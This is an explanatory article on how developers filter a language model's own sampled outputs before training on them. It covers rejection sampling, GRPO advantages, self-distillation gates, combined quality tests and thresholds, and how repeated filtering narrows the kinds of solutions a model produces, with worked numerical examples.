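# Filtering a Model's Own Outputs Before It Learns From Them: Quality Thresholds and Lost Exploration

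## Training a model on its own outputs

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of existing text. During post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions, solves problems and uses tools reliably. Some of the post-training material comes from people who write example answers, but much of it now comes from the model itself. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the score determines how the model's parameters change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, lists rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation among the core stages, and all three work this way.

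Some attempts hit a length limit before reaching an answer, some repeat a phrase endlessly, and many are wrong. Developers therefore often filter attempts before the model learns from them, using a rule that determines whether each attempt can contribute to an update. Papers also call this filter a "gate" or a "mask". It can keep a model from learning its own mistakes, but it can also discard the rare attempt from which the model would have learned the most.

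### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A trajectory, also called a rollout, is one sampled attempt, from the prompt to the point where the model stops, including any tool calls.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of generating, evaluating and updating. The trainer takes a batch of B prompts, and the policy samples G trajectories for each, for a total of B × G attempts. A scorer then assigns each trajectory a numerical reward. The scorer may be a verifier, meaning a check outside the model such as a test suite or an answer key, or a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. The trainer selects trajectories,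 uses their rewards to update the policy's parameters, and sends the new parameters back to the machines that generate text, where the updated policy answers the next batch.

Generation usually takes most of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues collect measurements from other groups that put its share at roughly 70% to more than 90%, with the highest figures for long outputs. A filter that judges finished trajectories saves none of that time. If its acceptance rate (the share of sampled trajectories that pass) is 25%, developers generate four trajectories, on average, for each one they train on.

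### Fine-tuning on accepted trajectories

The simplest update trains the model to reproduce the outputs that passed the filter. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, generated a new set with the tuned model, and repeated until accuracy stopped rising.

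In this scheme each trajectory contributes to the update in proportion to

1(correct) × ∇ log p(trajectory),

where the first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the direction in parameter space that makes the trajectory more probable. A rejected trajectory is multiplied by zero. It loses everything: neither the sound steps it contained nor the fact of its failure reaches the model. Zelikman and colleagues saw the consequence directly, since the loop stalled once the model had solved every problem within its reach. Their remedy, "rationalization", supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. With it, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had learned to answer directly.

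In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that rationalization produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, which an answer check cannot catch. Their method simplifies Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced earlier in 2023. ReST trains on outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold and trains again on the smaller set. Singh and colleagues used rewards of 0 or 1, so every threshold between them selects the same outputs. On competition mathematics and programming problems, Google's PaLM 2 models improved more when trained on their own filtered solutions than on human-written ones, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

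A model can learn little from a set of correct trajectories if most of them repeat the same few solutions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, studied rejection sampling fine-tuning, which runs the loop once: sample 100 solutions per question, discard those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, remove duplicates, and fine-tune on the rest. They counted two solutions as distinct if their lists of equations differed. A LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters produced 88.7 correct solutions per question, of which only 2.78 were distinct, while the 7-billion-parameter version produced 53.3, of which 5.25 were distinct. Compared with fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone, adding the generated solutions raised the smaller model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% but left the larger model's unchanged at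 about 54.5%. Increasing the randomness of sampling raised the larger model's count to 4.77 distinct solutions, so the shortage came partly from the sampling settings.

### Reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages

Reinforcement learning can also use the failures. It gives each trajectory an advantage, a measure of how much better the trajectory scored than expected for its prompt. A positive advantage makes the trajectory more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The older algorithm PPO estimates the expected reward with a critic, a second network that is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares the trajectories for one prompt with each other:

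Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of trajectory i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Every token in the trajectory receives the same advantage. One further term limits how far a single update can move the policy, and another penalises drift from a reference model.

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

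A filter might then reject the correct answer because it is too long. If it does so before the trainer computes the mean, the remaining rewards are all 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If it does so afterwards, the three wrong answers keep their advantages of −0.58, and the update makes them less likely without reinforcing any answer. If the filter instead rejects one of the wrong answers before the mean is computed, the correct answer's advantage falls to +1.41 and those of the two remaining wrong answers move to −0.71. Rejecting a trajectory therefore removes its own contribution to the update and can change the contributions of the others.

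Groups with identical rewards are common even without a filter. Gholipour and colleagues note that if the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G independent samples is all correct or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight samples and a prompt the policy solves 5% of the time, this probability is about 66%. Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one correct trajectory, and filtering it out removes the group's entire signal.

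*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that the negative signal helps. On two mathematics benchmarks, GRPO beat a version of rejection sampling fine-tuning that drew fresh samples from the current policy but ignored wrong answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative signal, because GRPO also used graded rewards, while the other method reinforced all correct answers equally.

*DeepSeekMath* also reported that reinforcement learning improved accuracy under majority voting but did not improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This suggests that the policy had become more consistent on problems it could already solve. Pass@k rewards variety as well as accuracy. For example, if one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and a second policy always solves one and never the other, both average 50% on a single try. With four tries,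 the first policy reaches about 94% and the second stays at 50%. Singh and colleagues found that pass@k rose with their filtered fine-tuning, which used different models and a different update, so the *DeepSeekMath* result does not hold for all training on a model's own outputs.

### On-policy distillation and self-distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In its older form the student learns from a fixed collection of texts, but in use it must continue from its own earlier tokens, and an early slip can carry it into situations that the collection never covered. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own trajectories, with the teacher scoring each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, compute at every position the gap between the teacher's probabilities T(v) and the student's probabilities S(v)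 for each possible next token v:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σᵥ T(v) log( T(v) / S(v) )

Training reduces this gap, averaged over the trajectory. On summarization, translation and arithmetic, students improved on their starting point 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with the older distillation methods.

A wrong trajectory is valuable here because the teacher can correct, token by token, a mistake that the student actually makes. If those corrections are good, rejecting the trajectory loses more than it would in reinforcement learning, where only a single number is lost. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the student already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

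The proviso matters more in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the correct answer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats self-distillation as one branch of on-policy distillation and organises the field around the conditions under which a teacher's guidance stays reliable. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-distillation often fails on wrong trajectories, because the informed teacher may still favour tokens that look plausible locally and so reinforce a trajectory that the verifier has marked as a failure. The paper therefore applies the distillation term only to trajectories with a positive advantage, so the model still learns from a wrong trajectory's negative advantage but not from the teacher's guidance on it.

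In Liu and colleagues' tests on a four-billion-parameter model, one variant of this method finished at 38.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 28.0% for GRPO and 37.8% for RLSD, a rival form of self-distillation. The variant differed more clearly from RLSD in entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. A policy that picks between two tokens with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, which drops to about 0.08 bits at odds of 99 to 1. RLSD's entropy fell almost to zero by step 250, while the variant's stayed much higher. Liu and colleagues credit the gate together with a schedule that fades the teacher's influence in and out, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

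### Why errors feed themselves

When a model trains on its own outputs, the updated policy generates the next round's data. A mistake that passes the filter therefore becomes more probable, appears in more trajectories and has more chances to pass again, whereas a mistake in a fixed dataset stays equally common. Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning spread this way. The scores also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps.

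Losses also compound, because training on the accepted outputs makes rejected approaches less probable and therefore rarer in the next batch. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed agents that began with varied reasoning and ended up repeating fixed templates, a form of training collapse the researchers named the "Echo Trap".

STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues restart each round of fine-tuning from the original model to limit how far the parameters drift. Each round still depends on the previous one, because the latest tuned model generates the training examples.

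### Selecting prompts, trajectories or tokens

Developers can select training data at several levels, and papers do not always make the level clear. Prompt selection chooses which prompts the model attempts. *Prompt replay* (2026), for example, favours prompts that the policy solves about half the time, since groups of attempts at these prompts are the most likely to mix successes with failures. Wang and colleagues' "trajectory filtering" is also prompt selection, because it keeps the prompts whose trajectories differ most in reward.

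Whole trajectories are selected after they are generated. Lambert works through a case with five prompts, four completions each, and a reward for every completion. Keeping the best completion for each prompt yields five training examples, including one for the fifth prompt whose reward is only 0.6. Keeping the five completions with the highest rewards overall instead takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth.

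Token selection filters within a trajectory. *ROSS* (2026) keeps an earlier trajectory intact as context but trains the model only on its verified segments, so that the model does not imitate the mistaken steps in a successful attempt.

The filters discussed here keep or discard whole trajectories, which makes them simple to build but makes each error serious.

### Exploration and the filter's dilemma

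Exploration means sampling approaches that the policy currently finds unlikely. A policy that never explores can only become more reliable at what it already does. An approach with a probability of 1% appears at least once in eight trajectories about 8% of the time, and in 64 trajectories about 47% of the time. A false rejection occurs when the filter discards a trajectory that would have improved the model. If the discarded trajectory used a rare approach, many rounds may pass before that approach appears again, and it may have become rarer by then.

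A filter can fail to distinguish bad outputs from good but unfamiliar ones. A proof attempt that abandons two approaches before finding a third is long, repeats itself in places and contains many tokens to which the policy assigned low probability. An attempt that is making no progress can have the same features. If both reach the token limit before stating a result, checking them against an answer key won't distinguish them either.

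## How several tests are combined into one filter

A single test rarely catches every kind of bad output. An attempt can stop on time with a wrong answer, or reach the right answer and then repeat its last line until it hits the token limit. Many developers therefore use a conjunctive filter, which accepts a trajectory only if it passes every one of several tests. For a trajectory τ with quality score q(τ) and threshold θ, a typical filter is

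F(τ) = 1(τ finished) × 1(τ not repetitive) × 1(q(τ) ≥ θ)

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and their product, F(τ), multiplies the trajectory's contribution to the update. A trajectory that fails any test therefore contributes nothing. If the filter added up scores instead, high quality could make up for a missing ending.

Some filters add test scores together but, like filters that multiply them, accept only outputs that pass every test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, trained a web-search agent with a reward of 0.5 for the correct format plus 0.5 for a correct answer, and gave 0 to anything in the wrong format. The reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so their threshold of 0.7 accepts a trajectory only if both format and answer are correct.

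### How the errors combine

Suppose a bad output has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, and the tests are independent, meaning that its results on some tests don't change its chance of passing the others. It passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so a filter that requires all three lets through 0.8% of bad outputs.

The same multiplication applies to good outputs. If each of three tests wrongly rejects 5% of them, 0.95³ = 85.7% pass and the filter loses 14.3%. With six such tests, it would lose 26.5%.

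Combined tests can reject unusual outputs much more often than average ones. A long solution by an unfamiliar route might pass the completeness test with probability 0.7, because it often runs into the token limit, and the other two tests with probability 0.9 each. Its chance of passing all three is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 57%. A developer who looked at each test separately would see rejection rates of 30%, 10% and 10%, and could easily miss that the filter discards 43% of these solutions.

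Real tests are seldom independent. An output that loops until the token limit fails the completeness test and the repetition test for the same reason. A simple model shows the effect. For a share c of outputs, suppose one common trait determines all three results, so that any output passing the strictest test passes the others too. For the rest, the tests are independent. The chance of passing the whole filter is then

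c × min(p₁, p₂, p₃) + (1 − c) × p₁p₂p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the pass rates of the three tests. When these rates are equal, c is also the correlation between any two tests.

| Output | Pass rates | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |
| Ordinary good | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 85.7% | 90.4% | 95% |
| Unusual good | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 57% | 63% | 70% |

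At c = 0.5, thirteen times as many bad outputs get through as with independent tests, while the loss of ordinary good outputs falls only from 14.3% to 9.6%. The tests can also be negatively correlated. If no good output fails more than one test, the total loss is the sum of each test's losses, which is 15% for ordinary good outputs and 50% for unusual ones.

Correlated mistakes also weaken tests that rely on agreement. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) samples eight answers per question and accepts an answer as the training label if enough of them agree. On 64 prompts, 96.3% of the attempts contained an answer that a program could extract, and 94.0% of the prompts passed the agreement test. Only 86.7% of the resulting labels were correct, so about 12.5% of all prompts passed with a wrong label. Eight samples from one policy share its systematic errors, so their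 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent solvers.

### Fixed, percentile and moving thresholds

With a fixed threshold, such as the 0.7 in *EvolveSearch*, the standard stays constant and the acceptance rate changes as the policy improves. A percentile threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 30% of each batch always keeps about 70%, so it discards good outputs from an excellent batch and accepts bad ones from a poor batch.

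A threshold can also depend on the policy's own performance. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scores answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The policy answers each query both with and without guidance, and the method identifies the criteria that the policy never meets without guidance but sometimes meets with it. A guided answer can serve as a teaching example only if it meets all of those criteria and scores higher on the full rubric than the policy's best unguided answer. The threshold rises as the policy improves, and queries where guidance brings no improvement are not used for distillation.

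### The order of the tests

If each test judges a trajectory in isolation, the order of the tests affects the amount of computation but not which trajectories pass. Zhang and colleagues check the format first and run their judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, only on trajectories that pass. If 30% of trajectories had the wrong format, the judge would have 30% fewer to evaluate. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library prime-rl, describes a different order, in which a teacher model scores each trajectory before the admission tests run. The library therefore does this scoring even for trajectories it then rejects.

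The order of the tests affects the result when one of them compares trajectories. Suppose a filter keeps the shortest correct attempt at each problem, and the policy produces a wrong attempt of 400 tokens and correct ones of 3,000 and 5,000. If the filter tests for correctness first, it keeps the 3,000-token attempt. If it picks the shortest first, only the wrong attempt remains, which then fails the correctness test, and the problem drops out of the training set.

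Percentile thresholds have the same sensitivity. If 20 of 100 outputs are broken and score 0, and the other 80 have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 30th percentile of all 100 is about 0.13. If the filter removes the broken outputs first, the 30th percentile of the remaining 80 is 0.30.

### Dropping, penalising or repairing a rejected trajectory

Dropping is the simplest option, but it leaves a gap in the batch. Prime-rl applies its admission tests to whole groups of attempts and samples a replacement for every group that fails a test. After the batch is complete, a separate step removes trajectories with zero advantage without replacing them.

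Replacing filtered groups can require many more samples. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. Resampling every group whose rewards were all identical, as the GRPO variant DAPO does, produced the fastest learning per update but required 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated policy was a single success probability rather than a language model, so the increase may differ in practice.

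Which groups the filter should drop depends on the update method. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) compares GRPO, which needs a mix of rewards within each group, with self-distillation from a successful attempt, which needs only one success. If the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight attempts are entirely correct. GRPO must discard these groups, but self-distillation can use them.

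Penalising keeps the trajectory and lowers its reward. *feat(orchestrator): add penalize action for gibberish/repetition filters* (anravich13-cloud, 2026), a June 2026 proposal for prime-rl, would let a filter record degenerate output, drop it, or cap its reward at a negative value (−1 by default) before the group average is computed. In the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze gives one argument for penalties: users see the model's outputs unfiltered, so training only on accepted outputs creates a mismatch between training and use.

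By default, prime-rl computes an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward. Suppose the four attempts in a group score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the last is gibberish.

- Dropping the gibberish leaves a mean of 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of +0.67 and the two ordinary wrong answers get −0.33 each.
- Penalising it changes the rewards to 1, 0, 0, −1, with a mean of 0. The correct answer gets +1 and the gibberish −1, but the ordinary wrong answers now get 0, so training no longer discourages them.

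A penalty also makes a false rejection more harmful. If the repetition test wrongly flags the correct answer instead, the rewards become −1, 0, 0, 0. The correct answer gets −0.75 and the three wrong answers get +0.25 each, so the update makes the wrong answers more probable. Dropping the correct answer would leave three equal rewards and no update from that prompt.

Failed outputs can sometimes be repaired and used. In *PAST* (2026), a teacher model continues a student's failed trajectory. If the initial continuations all fail, the teacher generates more, one at a time, until the group reaches a maximum size. If none succeeds, it generates one more full group, and the method skips the trajectory only if that group also fails. With a maximum group size of eight and a 10% chance of success per continuation, the method would find at least one successful continuation for 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about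 81%, of failed trajectories, using up to sixteen extra generations for each.

Some systems do more than keep or drop whole samples. When part of a trajectory comes from a version of the policy that is too old, Prime Intellect masks the outdated tokens and drops the sample only if no trainable token remains. *Rollout Correction*, from the documentation of the verl training library, describes combining a hard mask with continuous weights. The mask removes tokens or sequences whose probability has changed too much between generation and training, and the weights adjust the influence of the rest.

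### The group average and the size of the update

A rejected trajectory can affect the others even if the model never trains on it, because its reward may still count in the group's mean and standard deviation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works out the case of G correct answers with reward 1 and k added samples with reward 0. Each correct answer then has the advantage

A₁ = √( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

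With eight correct answers and no zeros, the rewards are all the same, so the advantage is 0. Counting one rejected trajectory as a zero raises it to 0.33, and counting eight raises it to 0.97. The model would learn more from the same eight answers only because the filter had rejected others. The paper also reports that a larger advantage did not lead to better performance.

*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) treats this shift as a bias. The method adds to each group a trajectory that the model should unlearn, with a reward below all the others. In the usual calculation, this addition lowers the mean, so a trajectory that was exactly average gets a positive advantage. The paper instead computes the mean and standard deviation from only the real trajectories. A penalty filter could do the same. In the gibberish example, the ordinary wrong answers would keep their −0.33, and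 the gibberish would receive a separate negative advantage.

Two teams could apply the same filter and still train with updates of very different sizes, depending on what they divide the total loss by. Suppose a batch has 64 trajectories of 1,000 tokens each and the filter accepts 16. Dividing by the 64,000 sampled tokens makes the update shrink as the acceptance rate falls. Dividing by the 16,000 accepted tokens gives each of them four times the weight, which preserves the scale of the update but makes it noisier because it is based on fewer examples. Prime-rl leaves masked tokens out of the denominator. The *Advanced RL Documentation* for Unsloth, a widely used fine-tuning library, lists division by the active tokens in the batch as the default and division by a constant as an alternative.

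### The three-part rule of Exploration-Distillation

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) filter solutions from an "explorer" model, which earns a bonus for novelty, before passing them to a separate student. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, accepts a mathematical solution only if its final answer is correct, it ends within a fixed token budget, and it contains no repetition loops. It then keeps the shortest accepted solution for each problem and passes on at most 500 solutions per round.

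The last two steps select among accepted solutions, and they may discard more than the pass-or-fail tests do. If a problem has ten accepted solutions, they discard nine. This prevents easy problems from dominating the student's data, but it also removes every alternative method and favours brevity. *EvolveSearch* instead keeps the accepted trajectory with the most tool calls for each query, then takes the 2,000 trajectories with the most calls overall. Both filters check correctness first and then select for style, so a trajectory that reaches the answer in one search could pass every quality test in *EvolveSearch* and still be left out of the training set.

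The filter gave a modest benefit in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method. With three explorers, the student averaged 48.95% on five mathematics benchmarks when it learned from every correct solution, and 49.47% when the full filter was applied. A single explorer with the full filter gave 48.93%, almost the same as three explorers with every correct solution kept. The ablation removed the token budget, the loop test and the choice of the shortest solution together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

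The effect looks larger in another comparison, on the AIME 2024 competition. Student models trained on unfiltered solutions before reinforcement learning scored 49.79%, slightly below the 50.05% from DAPO alone. With filtered solutions, they scored 52.76%. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, more than the difference between the filtered and unfiltered results. Filtering without the later reinforcement learning gave 49.84%, so the filter's benefit depended on that later training.

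*GATES* (2026) applies different standards to different training updates. When the student imitates a tutor's solutions, each solution must match the consensus answer and pass a set of guardrails. This strict filter makes sense because the student imitates whole solutions, including any flaws. When the student trains on its own attempts with token-level guidance, the method uses all its attempts at a question if the tutor's answers to that question agree strongly enough, without testing each attempt individually.

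### RELAY's quality mask and moving cutoff

*RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with self-distillation on medical and science questions. A judge model scores each answer against a rubric, and a frozen copy of the initial model with access to the rubric provides token-level guidance. The filter determines only which answers receive this guidance, and GRPO trains on all valid answer tokens.

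For an answer with reward r and advantage A, the rule is

w = q × 1( A > 0, or A ≈ 0 and r < κ )

The quality mask q is a small conjunctive filter. It is 1 if the answer is not empty, does not exceed the length limit, and has a finite reward and advantage. Despite its name, the mask requires no minimum quality. The cutoff κ starts at the 30th percentile of rewards among the first batch's valid answers, and each later batch updates it:

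new κ = 0.9 × old κ + 0.1 × (30th percentile of the current batch)

If κ is 0.40 and the batch percentile jumps to 0.60 and stays there, κ moves to 0.42 after one batch and to about 0.53 after ten. Smoothing keeps one odd batch from moving the cutoff far.

Unlike an ordinary quality threshold, this cutoff selects answers below it. An answer with zero advantage contributes nothing to GRPO's reward term, and if its score is also low, there is something for the teacher to correct. If κ is 0.35 and every answer in a group scores 0.2, all the advantages are zero and all the answers go to the teacher. If every answer scores 0.8, the advantages are still zero, but no answers go to the teacher. In a group scoring 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, only the best answer receives guidance. The middle two have zero advantage but score above κ, and the worst has a negative advantage, which already provides a training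 signal for GRPO. The initial 1.7-billion-parameter policy produced identical rewards in 10.9% of its groups of medical answers, so such ties are common enough to matter.

Zheng and colleagues compared selection rules on this model. The full rule improved the validation score by up to 7.9 points during the distillation stage, compared with 7.5 when only answers with positive advantage received guidance and 6.8 when all answers did. GRPO without a teacher gained 5.6. Guiding all answers also made them longer, averaging 2,262 tokens compared with 1,482.

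RELAY divides the distillation loss by the number of valid tokens, including those the filter excludes, so selecting 49% of tokens also roughly halves the total strength of the guidance. The gain might have come from weaker guidance rather than better selection. To test this, the researchers guided all answers at half strength, which gave 7.1 points, so selection seems to help beyond the change in strength. However, they trained only one seed per configuration, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

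### Removing one test at a time

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of a three-test rule contributes. Their tests control when the trainer refreshes the teacher, not which trajectories the student trains on. In their form of self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, and a refresh replaces it with the current student. A refresh at a bad moment copies the student's faults into the teacher, which is supposed to correct them.

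The rule allows a refresh only if all three conditions hold:

- **Spacing:** at least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
- **Reward:** the average reward over the last five steps exceeds its level at the last refresh by more than 0.05.
- **Length:** over the same five steps, the longest output is less than 3.2 times the average length.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions for 300 steps with the full rule, and again with each test removed.

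| Tests in use | Refreshes | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| No spacing test | 12 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| No reward test | 6 | 78.1% | 0% |
| No length test | 4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

Without the reward test, the model collapsed at step 218, even with the other two tests still in place. Removing the length test had the smallest effect. It allowed one additional refresh, at step 127, when the longest output was 3.41 times the average. Three runs of the full rule averaged 80.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so even the drop from removing the length test exceeds the variation between those runs.

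The length test can detect a few runaway outputs among normal ones, but it passes a model whose outputs are nearly all too long, which helps explain why it could not replace the reward test. In an earlier run with overly frequent refreshes, the average output jumped from about 2,555 to 6,690 tokens in one step and then stayed near the limit of 8,192. Once the average is 6,690, the longest output can be at most 1.22 times the average, well within the test's threshold.

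A wrong rejection also does less harm here than in a trajectory filter. After the third refresh, at step 130, the reward test required an average above 0.894, which the student never reached. The teacher therefore stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, but the student kept learning from it, and the student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. A trajectory filter that rejected everything for 170 steps would have left the student with nothing to learn from.

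## How a filter changes what the model learns

A filter accepts or rejects individual outputs, but training on the accepted ones changes the model's whole probability distribution. The filter's effect therefore depends on the distribution of the accepted outputs and on how closely training reproduces it.

### The accepted distribution

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the policy produces output y for prompt x, and let r(y,x) be the chance that the filter accepts that output. For a fixed rule such as a test suite, r is 0 or 1. For a judge model whose verdicts vary from run to run, r can lie anywhere in between. The probability of sampling y and then accepting it is p(y|x) × r(y,x), and the sum of this product over all outputs is the acceptance rate for the prompt:

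Z(x) = Σᵧ p(y|x) r(y,x)

Dividing by Z(x) gives the distribution of the accepted outputs:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) r(y,x) / Z(x)

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) uses this formula to describe code models that train repeatedly on their own programs. Here r is a compiler check, a test run or a reviewer's score. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs pulls the policy towards q.

For two outputs a and b, Z(x) cancels:

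q(a) / q(b) = p(a) / p(b) × r(a) / r(b)

An exact yes/no filter accepts every output that passes with probability r = 1, so it keeps the ratios among those outputs. If the policy writes one correct proof three times as often as another, the first is also three times as common in the accepted set. If the filter accepts 25% of all outputs, both proofs are four times as probable in the accepted set as they were under the policy. A filter with graded acceptance probabilities shifts the ratio towards the output it is more likely to accept.

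An output that the policy never produces has p = 0 and therefore q = 0. The model might still generalise from the accepted outputs to new ones, but Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B with three forms of self-training, and separately on a larger model's solutions that had passed an answer check. They compared the results on 22 competition problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training improved results on between 0 and 2 of these problems, while training on the larger model's solutions improved results on between 8 and 11. The comparison was inconclusive on the ten problems that the original model had never solved.

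### Repeated rounds

If the acceptance chance of each output stays fixed and every round of training reproduces q exactly, the probabilities after t rounds are proportional to

p₀(y|x) × r(y,x)ᵗ

where p₀ is the initial policy. With a yes/no filter, rᵗ equals r, so rounds after the first change nothing. With a graded filter, small differences compound. Take two outputs that start out equally likely, one accepted 90% of the time and the other 80%. After ten rounds the first is about 3.2 times as likely as the second, and after twenty rounds more than ten times. The process stops changing only when all the probability sits on outputs with the highest acceptance chance.

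The same arithmetic applies to whole methods of solving a problem. Suppose a model uses a short method for 90% of its outputs, all of which pass the filter, and a long method for the other 10%, of which 60% pass. The acceptance rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the long method's share of the accepted outputs is 0.06 / 0.96 = 6.25%.

The long method's share in later rounds depends on what the model learns about that method. If the model learns to produce only long attempts that pass, the filter removes none of them and the share stays at 6.25%. If it learns only how often to use each method, 40% of the long attempts keep failing and the share shrinks every round. The middle column below shows a case in between, where the long method's failure rate halves each round.

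| Rounds | Model learns which long attempts pass | Failure rate halves each round | Pass rate stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 6.25% | 4.2% | 0.07% |

Real training can fall anywhere between the outer columns, depending on whether passing and failing attempts differ in a way the model can learn. If the failing attempts waste tokens restating the problem and then hit the length limit, the model can learn from the accepted ones to avoid this, and the pass rate should rise. If a noisy judge rejects 40% of long attempts at random, the accepted and rejected ones look alike, and the model can learn only to use the long method less.

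In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated rounds of a related kind of selection. A person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the output's reward, and the next model trains on the picks. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^R and renormalises, so t rounds multiply it by e^(tR) before renormalising. The resulting distribution maximises a standard reinforcement learning objective, reward minus β times the divergence from the initial model, with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one fully converged run of reinforcement learning with β = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward falls to zero and that the model converges to its initial distribution restricted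 to the top-scoring outputs, which keep their original relative probabilities. Showing people fewer candidates slows the process, since no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the analysis to raters who disagree and make mistakes, and showed that small changes in the reward can produce large changes in this limiting distribution. For example, if two outputs tie for the top score, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, but if one scores slightly higher, it eventually takes all the probability.

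Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution every round stabilises the loop. For a choice among K candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove stability when the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 75% for four candidates. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and smaller shares can keep a method from disappearing. In the two-method example, if a fifth of each round's data is unfiltered output from the original policy, the long method settles at about 3.9% even when its pass rate never improves. The drawback is that the model also trains on some outputs the filter would have rejected.

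### The target and the divergence

A policy rarely matches q exactly, so the kind of error that training allows also matters. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) argues that filtering is a sound way to define the target, and that models lose diversity because of how training approximates it. The paper's target is the original model's distribution with every incorrect answer removed. Among distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

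KL divergence is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), is large when the model gives too little probability to something in the target, while reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), is large when the model produces something outside the target. For example, we can compare two imperfect models of a target that contains two correct proofs, each with probability 50%.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
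|---|---|---|
| Writes only the first proof | infinite | 1 bit |
| Writes each proof 45% of the time and a wrong one 10% | 0.15 bits | infinite |

Forward KL is lower for the second model, which covers both proofs but makes mistakes, while reverse KL is lower for the first, which is always right but no longer covers half of the target distribution.

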